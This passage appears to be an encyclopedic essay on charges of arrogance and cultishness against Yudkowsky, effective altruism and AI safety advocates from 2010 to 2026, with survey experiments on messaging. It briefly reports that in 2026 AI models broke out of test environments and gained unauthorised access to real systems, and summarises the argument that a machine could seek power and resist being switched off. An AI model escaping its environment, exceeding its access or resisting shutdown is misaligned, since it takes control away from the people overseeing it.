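Three more posts followed within days. *Other Existential Risks* (2010) began to examine whether research on safe AI was the best way for a group like the institute to prevent a catastrophe. Two days later, *The Importance of Self-Doubt* moved from how people interpreted Yudkowsky's statements to what he believed about himself, which is much harder for outsiders to establish.

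A commenter called JRMayne had already read the meteorite remark as a claim to be the most important person in human history, and thought it made the institute much less likely to achieve anything. Another reply complained that readers were confusing what Yudkowsky had claimed with what someone might take him to be claiming. The author asked Yudkowsky for a public disclaimer, got none, and treated the silence as confirmation. The new post argued that nobody could have good reason to believe they were that important before visibly changing humanity's fate, and that anyone who did believe it suffered from "extreme delusions of grandeur". The author leaned towards thinking that Yudkowsky believed it, but allowed that the whole thing might be a public relations problem.

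The institute's silence was poor evidence, because its staff had spent that week running their conference, the Singularity Summit. Airedale then pointed to Yudkowsky's essay "The Level Above Mine", in which he acknowledges that some people are more able than he is. The post's author added a correction saying that the essay was reassuring and made the charge significantly less likely to be true, but still asked for a disclaimer.

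The author, multifoliaterose, had a personal reason to care about this. For a time in high school, they believed that a watchmaker God had sent them to save the human race, and the post describes that period too as one of extreme delusions of grandeur. They had also loved video games in which a band of friends saves the world, and felt a sense of kinship on first reading Yudkowsky. This account of the critic's own past is the closest thing in the dispute to first-hand evidence of a messiah complex. Someone with that history may recognise the signs sooner than other people, or may see them where they aren't.

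Others used checklists to try to settle whether the group behaved like a cult. One commenter on the first post applied two published lists of the signs of a cult, by Eileen Barker and Shirley Harrison, and concluded that LessWrong was probably a cult by either one. Another applied the same lists and concluded that it probably was not, judging that two to four of Barker's six signs applied and only one applied strongly. The second commenter also offered to give $50 to charity if anyone could show that the institute overpaid Yudkowsky. Someone looked up the tax filing, which listed his 2008 pay as $88,610, a comfortable salary but less than people usually have in mind when they suspect a religious leader of getting rich. The median income where he lived was about $69,000.

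Some readers who agreed with much of the criticism disliked how personal it had become, and one would have preferred that the parts about Yudkowsky be sent by private email. The author came to agree. In October 2010, *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* listed eight mistakes, including posting during the conference, making personal criticisms before trying other approaches, and not showing a draft to a supporter of the institute. The author had also misunderstood some of what the institute did, and had learned this from long conversations with Shulman after posting.

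Several of the mistakes concern credibility. The author had stated a very low estimate of Yudkowsky's chance of success before giving any reasons, and had praised charities working in poor countries without explaining why. Some readers concluded that multifoliaterose had an agenda and stopped taking the argument seriously. The author had described this carry-over effect and noticed the irony of being subject to it.

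### Candour, good allies and the people put off

Some commenters thought the proposed remedy would do more harm than the problem itself. One argued that if donors paid staff to watch their words, people would notice the insincerity and trust them less. This commenter had expected Yudkowsky to squirm at the awkward questions in his video debates, and was impressed when he answered them directly and sounded reasonable. Vladimir_Nesov, another LessWrong user, argued that people cannot choose how confident to be, and that appearing less confident than they are amounts to lying.

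*Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* answers that a speaker can give the reasons before the conclusion, which sounds less confident without saying anything false. This is good advice for an essay but doesn't help much when somebody asks a direct question. A commenter had raised such a question, asking what Yudkowsky should say if a potential donor asks whether the institute's work is worth more than what everybody else is doing.

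Part of the reply was that an organisation can be the best place to donate the next thousand dollars without its staff being the most important people alive. Some politicians, for example, may matter more but not need the money. This distinction is useful because it would have let the institute ask for donations without making the claim that caused the trouble. But multifoliaterose also thought that claim was false, and so didn't really face the choice between honesty and tact that someone who believed it would.

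Confidence that looks like arrogance can attract some people and repel others. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* describes "the arrogance of the autodidact" in Yudkowsky's writing and calls it part of his charm. In a later Effective Altruism Forum exchange under *Why defensive writing is bad for community epistemics*, one participant is moved to tears when people say openly that they might do more good than the philosopher Peter Singer, because they are giving up the appearance of humility to say what they believe. The other replies that successful conmen and cult leaders are confident too, and that cult leaders' confidence is often sincere.

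Yudkowsky replied to the first post that he would rather have "a few really good rationalists as allies" than many mediocre ones who find the idea cool and then do nothing. He was thinking of the top 5% of readers, and he cared how far the ideas spread mainly because a bigger audience has a bigger top 5%. Critics answered that the other 95% give money and elect governments, and multifoliaterose added that Yudkowsky alienated even the best people more often than he needed to.

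Who was right depends on what the institute was for. A dozen people trying to solve a mathematical problem need a few brilliant recruits and can ignore almost everybody else, while people who want laws need voters and officials. Yudkowsky said at the time that he expected little from Congress. *Rationality, EA and being a movement*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same disagreement. Effective altruism had produced many people who wanted to become AI safety researchers, which seems to support recruiting widely. Two participants in that discussion objected that most of the progress in AI safety had come from individuals, including Yudkowsky, and owed little to any mass movement.

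The harshest reply reached the forum second-hand, in a post by multifoliaterose. In it, multifoliaterose understood Vassar to believe that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth having, and invited Vassar to correct this if it was wrong. Some commenters found the position reasonable. Others said that people with money and power are often not very rational, but that their money would still help. In multifoliaterose's experience, most highly intelligent people aren't especially open to strange claims, and a closed-minded person can still do good research once convinced.

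A newcomer to the forum made a calmer version of the argument. Someone who thinks a group is mad won't donate, but neither will someone who has never heard of it, so a group may raise more money by provoking strong reactions, both favorable and unfavorable. This works only if the people who are put off keep their opinion to themselves. If they warn their friends, or if their friends avoid the subject to stay respectable, the group also loses people who might have donated.

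An invented example shows how much the result depends on the weight given to each person. Suppose 1,000 people hear a speaker claim a special role in saving the world. The claim wins over 10 of them, who each go on to do 20 units of useful work, and puts off 150, who would each have done 1 unit. It gains 200 units of work and loses 150, so it was worth making. Small changes in these assumptions would reverse the result.

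| Assumption (all figures invented) | Gained | Lost | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example as stated | 200 | 150 | +50 |
| Each person put off would have done 2 units | 200 | 300 | −100 |
| Four of the ten would have joined after a plainer talk | 120 | 150 | −30 |
| Half of those put off would never have helped | 200 | 75 | +125 |
| One of those put off would have done 60 units | 200 | 209 | −9 |

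Yudkowsky's preference for a few excellent allies amounts to placing a high value on each person won, and the view attributed to Vassar amounts to placing a low value on each person lost. Neither they nor their critic offered a count. The row about the plainer talk deserves more attention than it received in the dispute. An ally who says that Yudkowsky's boldness won them over may be right, but a careful version of the same argument might have won them too. The last row shows how one person, such as the head of a foundation or a respected professor, can outweigh the rest of the audience.

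### What readers asked for in 2012

In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, published a post on LessWrong titled "The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem". Some people had read one of his essays as boasting. He asked readers for the worst examples of the institute's arrogance and for advice on what to do about it.

One reader answered that the staff talked about "saving the world" a lot, which made Yudkowsky and a few colleagues sound like the Justice League. A more common answer was that the institute should demonstrate its skill with work other people could check, such as new mathematical results, journal papers, or the solution of a recognised problem in another field. One reader recalled the institute saying that it had 30 to 40 publishable papers on decision theory, but could find no scientific publications by its staff. Another suggested recruiting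 established experts over forty.

Muehlhauser mentioned Yudkowsky's early work on safe AI, his long series of essays on rationality, and his extremely popular Harry Potter novel. A commenter described how this list would look to a stranger and asked of the novel, "How is this relevant to saving the world, again?" Someone else replied that it was very relevant in practice, because friends who had enjoyed the novel were more willing to hear about Yudkowsky's other work. That is fair, but the novel helps only with people who have read it, while a list of publications means something even to people who will never read them.

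Publishing would also have addressed the cause of the carry-over problem. On multifoliaterose's account, the problem began with a claim nobody could verify, and a proof or an experiment lets outsiders judge ability for themselves. It is less clear whether papers would have changed many minds. One commenter doubted that the people demanding papers would behave any differently if they got them. A long-standing donor replied that the lack of papers was one of the main reasons they had sometimes wondered whether to keep giving. Another donor compared giving to the institute with giving to a webcomic, because they were paying for the entertainment in Yudkowsky's writing. Papers would probably have made no difference to that donor.

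Yudkowsky suspected instead that many people have an instinctive alarm for someone "trying to accomplish goals beyond your social status", and that they make up their reasons afterwards. He thought any good theory of why people found the institute arrogant should also explain why so many of them couldn't stand the hero of his novel. He had a point, since other readers reported friends who wanted to punch the boy in the face. If the reaction is that quick and general, a list of publications would do little to prevent it.

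A user called XiXiDu answered by collecting passages in which Yudkowsky had written about other AI researchers. In one, he described leaving a mainstream conference early because the people there were so far below the big names in the field. Another participant asked whether any of these statements was actually false. XiXiDu thought at least one was, but said the question hardly mattered for public relations. A third commenter thought it mattered a great deal, because a small group that claims to understand AI better than a whole field, including Google and IBM, is making a claim that is unlikely on its face and should have achievements to match.

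Some of the difficulty comes from the task itself. One reader wrote that there isn't enough social status in the world for anyone to announce the greatest threat in history, name themselves as the best people to deal with it, and ask for money. Another replied that if saving the world takes more status than a human being can have, the world is lost even if saving it would be easy. Both remarks concern an organisation that presents itself as the rescuer. A group that says the danger is serious and that it works on one part of the problem needs much less status for people to listen.

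In this discussion, multifoliaterose, who had written the 2010 posts, took back part of the original complaint. Multifoliaterose now thought that academics have an unusually strong rule against boasting, and that the criticism was mistaken to the extent that it assumed everyone else shares that rule. This weakens the 2010 evidence, because the friends who disliked Yudkowsky's remarks came from mathematics departments, where people probably react to self-praise more strongly than, say, investors do. The institute still needed help from this group, however.

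### Karnofsky's critique and the notes of 2014

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he did not recommend giving to the institute. He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell and had influence over donors. Much of his case concerned the technical arguments about AI.

Karnofsky also saw no compelling evidence for the institute's claims of special ability. Much of what its staff and supporters wrote implied that they reasoned better than other people in general, not just about AI. Supporters had referred him to Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. He had read most of them, enjoyed them and disagreed with little, but he did not think they proved that Yudkowsky was unusually rational, just as good essays about basketball would not prove that their author could play.

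This is a better objection than the one about delusions of grandeur, because it doesn't depend on what Yudkowsky privately thought. Donors who cannot judge the technical work have to judge the people doing it. If those people say they reason exceptionally well, a donor can ask what they have done that others would have failed to do. The institute could have answered with a record of achievements, but denying grandiosity would have proved very little.

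Muehlhauser read a draft and agreed that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or mistaken in ways that the institute had never clearly explained in writing. This was much the response that the critics of 2010 might have hoped for, and Karnofsky counted the public admission as a significant point in the institute's favour. Muehlhauser still thought the institute deserved donations and set out his reasons in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*.

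Karnofsky's later career counts against the strongest form of the carry-over argument. He had read the institute's claims about itself closely and found them unconvincing, but he did not dismiss the danger, and he helped lead Open Philanthropy when it made AI safety a priority in 2016. He was not a typical listener, though, because his job was to judge causes separately from the charities that promote them. A mathematician who hears one remark in a video has less reason to separate the two.

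In February 2014 multifoliaterose added notes to the old posts, writing that the institute, by then called MIRI, had changed substantially since 2010 and that the criticisms no longer applied. In the note on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, multifoliaterose added that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute, and that the post's concerns were legitimate but less important than they had seemed. The author left the argument about how dislike spreads from a speaker to a cause unchanged.

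## The charge in scholarship, the press and politics, 2022 to 2026

Most of the people who complained about the Singularity Institute's self-importance between 2010 and 2012 were its own readers and donors, and they wanted its cause to succeed. The critics who took up the complaint after 2022 were mainly outsiders who wanted AI safety advocates to have less influence. Some were left-wing scholars and others worked for President Trump, and they agreed on little except that the advocates had too high an opinion of their own role.

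### Scholars who say the framing serves power

In November 2022, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had led research on AI ethics at Google, argued in Wired that effective altruists, in the name of saving humanity, had helped to fund and staff the race to build the AI systems they feared. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed a few weeks earlier, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors.

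The evidence supports a good part of this. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial, says that effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic because they thought people who understood the dangers should control the technology, and that they have probably sped up its development by creating more competitors. Defenders can reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, since Microsoft invested $1 billion two years later. That reply is weaker for Anthropic, whose early staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism. However, neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei, who run the company, has identified as an effective altruist.

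In 2024 Gebru and Émile Torres made a broader argument in the journal First Monday. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four hope technology will carry people beyond their biological limits and, in some versions, out into space. Gebru and Torres argue that all seven movements share members, roots in twentieth-century eugenics and a vision of the future, and that this vision drives companies to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could do almost any mental task. They also argue that nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything, so researchers should build tools for defined tasks instead. This engineering argument doesn't depend on the history, and many people who fear extinction would agree with it.

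In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) applies the thesis to AI safety itself. Torres argues that the field's founders wanted a utopia of digital posthumans, then noticed that the technology needed to reach it might kill everyone. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed that humanity give up whole fields of research. The founders, in Torres's account, rejected this because it would also mean giving up the utopia, and set out to make superintelligence safe enough to deliver it. Since they counted anything that prevented the utopia as an existential catastrophe, Torres concludes that an "aligned" AI simply means one that brings about the utopia. Torres calls the field's traditional aims "broadly pro-extinctionist".

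Torres has a point about the founding documents. Bostrom's 2002 paper counts it as an existential disaster if people survive but can never become posthuman, which few members of the public would call a disaster. But the definition also covers extinction, which someone can want to prevent without accepting the rest of the definition. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case doesn't depend on a posthuman future. Yudkowsky, who is central to Torres's story, now wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, which is close to what Joy proposed. Torres could answer that Yudkowsky still hopes for the utopia later. That may be true, but a halt would protect people alive today just as well whatever its supporters hope for in the distant future.

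The thesis faces stronger rival explanations when it is used to explain the race to build AI. Philip Ball recounts in Prospect that researchers discussed how to build thinking machines at a conference in 1956, and some of them expected human-like machines within a couple of decades. Effective altruism emerged half a century later. Companies today also have an obvious commercial reason to build such machines.

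Ball objects to how people come to be seen as experts. He argues that technology companies have for years cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that warnings of extinction fit the myth because only an exceptional genius could build something so dangerous. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who says that journalists are credulous towards industry insiders, whether they promise paradise or doom, and put everyone else in a "sceptics box". O'Sullivan's essay in Noema criticizes the same myth, describing prophets who must protect humanity from their own inventions.

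Ball thinks the industry may now believe its own myth, so he isn't accusing anyone of lying. He is right that building AI doesn't make a person good at estimating the odds of extinction. But he relies heavily on doubts about whether AI could be conscious or have human qualities such as empathy. The warnings don't depend on either, because a system that breaks into another company's computers is dangerous whether or not it feels anything.

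Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, makes the charge through satire. Greenwood imagines that the United States has put a clique of young bloggers in charge of drone safety. They fear that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people, and they call this the most important problem humanity has ever faced. They also live in the same group houses as the drone companies' staff and dismiss the drones that are already hitting passenger jets. The point about social ties has some merit, because people who share houses and parties with a company's employees will find it harder to regulate that company. But the dogs make the danger of superintelligence look ridiculous from the start, so the satire will not persuade anyone who thinks that danger is real.

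### Accepting AI safety and rejecting doom

Other critics want AI companies to be careful but think the talk of extinction is wrong. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), an essay for Quillette, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. The essay followed a quarrel with Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who had written on LessWrong as Yvain. Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. He had challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake, but Pinker declined because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth.

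Pinker begins with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, and points out that 2027 is about six weeks away. This is a little unfair, because in the passage he quotes, the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. The authors' most likely date for AI to become extremely capable was 2027, and Pinker acknowledges that their median dates were somewhat later.

Pinker's scepticism goes back to his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, which argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and that engineers test dangerous systems before relying on them. Advocates answer with an argument Bostrom popularised in *Superintelligence* (2014), that a machine could seek power without craving it, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the machine has more resources and nobody can switch it off.

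The events of 2026 favour the advocates on testing. According to *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, which is the sort of careful engineering Pinker expected, but they did so after the models had got out.

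The Economist editorial also takes a middle position. It calls the charge of cultishness "too crude", credits effective altruists with predicting how fast AI would improve, and notes that many recent incidents resemble scenarios from their old blog posts. But it faults them for giving too little weight to duties such as keeping promises and looking after one's family. An essay in Compact makes this objection more strongly, accusing effective altruists of treating a parent's preference for their own child as an evolutionary defect. The objection is a conservative version of Crary's argument about special obligations, and the same reply applies.

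The dispute over probability matters more in practice for some policies than for others. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand can support better testing as readily as someone who puts it at one in four. The two would probably disagree about a ban on stronger models, because it would be very expensive.

### Religious critics and the false saviour

Christian critics object to others taking the role of saviour because they believe it belongs to Christ. The investor Peter Thiel, an early funder of the Singularity Institute, gave four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025. He said the Antichrist would win power by talking constantly about the end of the world and offering a global government as protection. Thiel suggested that today such a figure would try to stop science, and named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples.

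Earlier critics said that advocates wrongly imagined themselves as saviours, while Thiel warned that the public might accept them as saviours and lose its freedom. The fear has some merit, and some longtermists share it. Forethought makes much the same point with its example of an authoritarian world government. But countries can agree to limit a technology without creating a world government, as they did when they banned most nuclear tests in 1963.

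In May 2026, an essay in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, added a theological objection. It coined the phrase "The Evil God Delusion" for the belief that people could build a malevolent deity, which it says no Christian can accept. The essay argues that doomers remove God from the story, leaving humanity defenceless, and decide that only they can stop the danger. It then asks who would control AI if "we" cannot be trusted with it.

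The theology will persuade only people who share it, and even they could worry about a machine that is merely dangerous. But anyone can reasonably ask who should hold the keys. Campaigners who want a halt usually answer that governments should. The question is harder for advocates who would rather have a trusted company build the technology first, because they are asking the public to trust particular people.

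### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he was leaving the industry altogether, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Coxon wrote that the developers of AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. In longer extracts quoted in The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*, he insists that this is not a marketing stunt and says that executives tone down their fears for the press. He hoped companies could agree to slow down, and thought a temporary ban on improving the models might be necessary.

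Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That evening Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

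The Associated Press reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By September 13 they had 169 million views. The blogger paddo (2026) calculated in *I Agree With Jacob* that this was 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's earlier safety resignation from OpenAI, which would put Leike's at about 6 million. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so the number of people who read Coxon's posts must be much lower.

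The attention also had consequences. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. On September 12 he published an essay asking the industry to slow down while governments put rules in place. NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's AI laboratory endorsed the idea. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies called for tighter regulation.

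Nobody knows why Coxon's warning spread so much further than earlier ones. Ball found it odd that a junior researcher set off the panic, and suggests that unease had been building for so long that one more warning was enough. The models' escapes that summer had given people something concrete to worry about, and Hubinger's reply made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

Others suspected a publicity campaign. *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, by the right-wing researcher DataRepublican, describes how influencers on X traced the funding of groups that supported a slowdown and kept finding effective altruist donors. Torres, who has very different politics, also thought the publicity looked coordinated. It may have been. Activists routinely plan publicity for a resignation. Coordination would not make Coxon's statements false, but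 it would make the number of views a worse guide to what the public cared about before the campaign began.

Coxon drew attention, but his audience may not have understood the danger. Digi24's *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's, says Coxon admitted a week later that it was very hard to convey specific ways AI might kill everyone, and that he needed to work on explaining them. He also said going more slowly could reduce the risk to zero, a much more hopeful message than the one that made him famous.

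### How the Trump administration used the charge

President Trump responded within days of Amodei's essay. On September 14 he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (The New Republic, *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*) and alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centres. The same day he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". In another post, he called the people warning about AI "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" (Mother Jones, *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained*, 2026).

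The slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" appeared that week on an official Defense Department account, over a picture of Trump saluting. Axios and Fortune both attribute the post to the department, though some writers have credited it to Trump himself. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, called the movement "defective altruism", a pun the socialist Nathan Robinson had used as a title in 2022.

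*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 17 that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Axios obtained a White House memo that followed, which called the movement's ideology globalist and cult-like (Yáñez-Richards, 2026, *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*). According to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the memo also accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families", a reference to those who campaign against animal suffering.

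Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, explains why the Trump administration attacked effective altruism. The administration feared that slower AI development would mean losing ground to China and a fall in share prices. Attacking an unpopular movement was a way to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. If that was the aim, the early results were poor, because public hostility to AI seemed to grow during the campaign.

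The accusations also conflict with one another. People spreading a hoax know that it is false, whereas cult members believe what they preach. Vice President JD Vance voiced both kinds of suspicion in a single week. He first said that AI companies begging for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse". He later said everyone he knew described Amodei as "very earnest", with a deeply held belief and no plan to use regulation against competitors.

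Trump later softened his tone. Reuters reported in early November that he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. He still opposed heavy regulation, but his acceptance of guardrails meant he was no longer treating the whole danger as a hoax.

Trump's side was never united on the matter. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported that in May more than 60 of his allies, including the former White House strategist Steve Bannon, had asked him to test and approve the most powerful models before companies released them. Criticism of effective altruism also came from the left. In the same weeks, Futrelle (2026) wrote in The Nation article *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?* that the movement's excesses were far worse than the doomerism Trump complained about.

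### Did the warning provoke the charge?

The accusation that Coxon's side was cultish seems to predate his stark language. In December 2023, *How effective altruism, described by some as a cult* (Bordelon, 2023) reported in Politico that more and more people described the movement that way. A New York Post story, reposted in May 2026 in Awesome Capital's *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026), made the charge four months before Coxon resigned. His resignation gave officials a reason to repeat it.

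Coxon's wording probably mattered little, because he had claimed no special part in saving anyone. Critics based the charge on his supporters' donors and friends. An advocate who drops all talk of saving the world can therefore still expect opponents of the policy to use the word "cult". This case doesn't show whether dropping such talk helps with listeners who have no stake in the outcome.

In Fortune (2025), Matthew Adelstein, a blogger who defends effective altruism, laughed off the accusation, saying that a group that saves 50,000 lives a year "would be some cult". This is a good answer to people who think the movement does nothing useful, but a group can save lives and still treat dissenters badly. Adelstein argued more convincingly that a risk does not become less serious because some wealthy people take it seriously.

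Singer asks in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* how an administration that created a Department of Government Efficiency can object to effectiveness. His 1972 essay on famine inspired the founders of effective altruism, and he points to GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health has received much more money than AI for many years. Both replies correct the idea that effective altruism is just a campaign about AI, but neither answers the complaint about the AI campaigners.

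Robinson also conceded that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand, and said the scrutiny had made people curious. AFP spoke to Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who had found the turn towards AI "a little bit off-putting" and later decided he was wrong. He is a small counterexample to the 2010 theory that people who are put off by the messenger give up on the subject. But AFP met him at an effective altruism conference, so it would have missed anyone who was put off and stayed away.

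The published attacks show that Trump officials, conservative outlets and some writers on the left are making the charge. They are a poor guide to how many people believe it, partly because writers copy one another. One newspaper story becomes several blog posts, and "Doomer Industrial Complex", a phrase from the Trump adviser David Sacks, appears in report after report. A hundred articles may contain only a handful of independent judgements, and the people who read them may not be convinced.

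### Company leaders and campaigners

Critics accuse two opposed groups of having a messiah complex. Some leaders of AI companies say the technology is dangerous and that they should build it because others would be less careful. Campaigners at groups such as PauseAI say nobody should build it yet. Both may believe they are protecting humanity, but only the company leaders gain money and power by acting on that belief.

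In September 2026, James Poulos wrote in The Blaze that doomers want to "create an evil god so we can save the world from it". This is a hostile but recognisable description of a company that builds what it fears. It makes no sense when applied to PauseAI, which doesn't want such a god built. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* also lumps different groups together when it calls the whole effective altruism movement a "secular cult" known for hubris and apocalyptic prophecies. The movement includes people who work at AI companies and people who want to shut those companies down.

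Coxon himself made the charge against company leaders. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the danger but felt compelled to race because somebody less careful might otherwise win. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company had no right to take on everyone's behalf. Gebru raised the same objection in 2022, but Coxon had worked at Anthropic and takes extinction far more seriously than she does.

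Vance's best-known remark had the same target. At a summit in Los Angeles, he asked why people at the frontier of AI announced that they had built Frankenstein and then proposed "a one-world governance structure" as the solution. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he told them. Campaigners have also been asking the companies to stop. They disagree with Vance about how to achieve this, because a company that stops alone leaves the work to its rivals, and the government rules he rejected are the most obvious way to make all of them stop together.

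## Experiments on the message and on the messenger

Experiments can show, within limits, how an ordinary listener reacts to hearing that AI might kill everyone, which attacks by politicians and journalists don't. Nearly all the experiments on AI vary the message rather than the messenger. Most of what psychologists know about messengers comes from studies of vegetarians, feminists and people who give to distant strangers.

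### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

If the distraction argument holds for public opinion, reading about extinction should make people worry less about the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi tested this prediction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

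One group of participants read five news headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

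The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating. An asterisk marks a result that stays statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many at the usual threshold would give three or four false alarms even if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | Earlier study | June 2024 study |
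| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines about existential risks raised the rating for those risks by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reduce people's belief that AI can cause present harms, and in February they increased it.

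The exception is the fall of 0.42 in how serious people thought present harms would be, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. Such a fall would be expected if the distraction argument were right. It appeared in the May study, the only one that included Britons, but the June study did not reproduce it. The June margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible but a large one looks unlikely.

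Participants rated each risk separately, so unlike a committee with limited time, they could worry more about extinction without worrying less about anything else. The control group had also lived through 2023, when extinction by AI was front-page news. The experiments therefore measure the effect of five more headlines on people who had already seen many, and cannot show what the public would think if nobody had ever raised the subject.

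Even so, the result persuaded people. The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* calls it "rather definitive" and quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who responded to the paper by admitting that he had been wrong about distraction, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguishes the opinions of individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from the coalitions that lobby governments, and thinks that experience since 2023 hasn't supported the worry about coalitions either. A commenter on the post points out that even if extinction talk doesn't reduce concern about present harms, talk of present harms could still reduce concern about extinction. Someone who fears extinction might reasonably want to know whether stories about biased software have that effect.

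None of this tests "save the world" framing directly. The headlines described a danger and left out anyone who claimed to be averting it.

### Liking a cause and acting on it

In November 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders and charities, published three pilot studies of how people react to the vocabulary of effective altruism. Open Philanthropy paid for part of the work.

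In the first pilot, about 1,400 American adults rated how much they liked a movement that promotes giving resources to each of eight causes. Each person saw, at random, either a moderate or a more controversial description of each cause. The moderate description of AI work was about making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", while the controversial one mentioned threats that could lead to human extinction. The controversial descriptions generally got lower ratings. The gap was large for work on digital minds and factory farming but absent for climate change and pandemics, even though the controversial pandemic description also mentioned the destruction of humanity.

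Mentioning the end of the world doesn't automatically put people off. Rethink Priorities suggests that such talk about pandemics may no longer sound alarmist after COVID-19. The two AI descriptions are a poor test of the word "extinction" because only the moderate one mentions research and regulation.

The second pilot split about 2,100 Americans into three groups, who saw only the names of various ideas, only descriptions of them, or both. Longtermism did worst in all three groups and was most often picked as the least favourite. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well throughout, and when shown by name alone it came just behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving". Most of the other names did poorly without a description, mainly because people gave neutral answers, presumably not knowing what the names meant.

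In the third pilot, about 1,200 British adults rated items, each presented with a name and a description, on a scale from 1 to 7. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. Rethink Priorities estimated that around 70% of people would choose effective giving, the next-lowest item, over longtermism if they had to pick one.

The estimate is a probability of superiority, the chance that a person rates one item above another. It is calculated from ratings, and nobody chose directly between the items. Analysts usually count a tie as half, so if 55 people in a hundred rated effective giving higher, 15 rated longtermism higher and 30 rated them the same, the result would be 70%. A result of 50% means that neither item is ahead. The result is 51% for AI safety against global catastrophic risk reduction, which is close to even, and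 78% for AI safety against longtermism.

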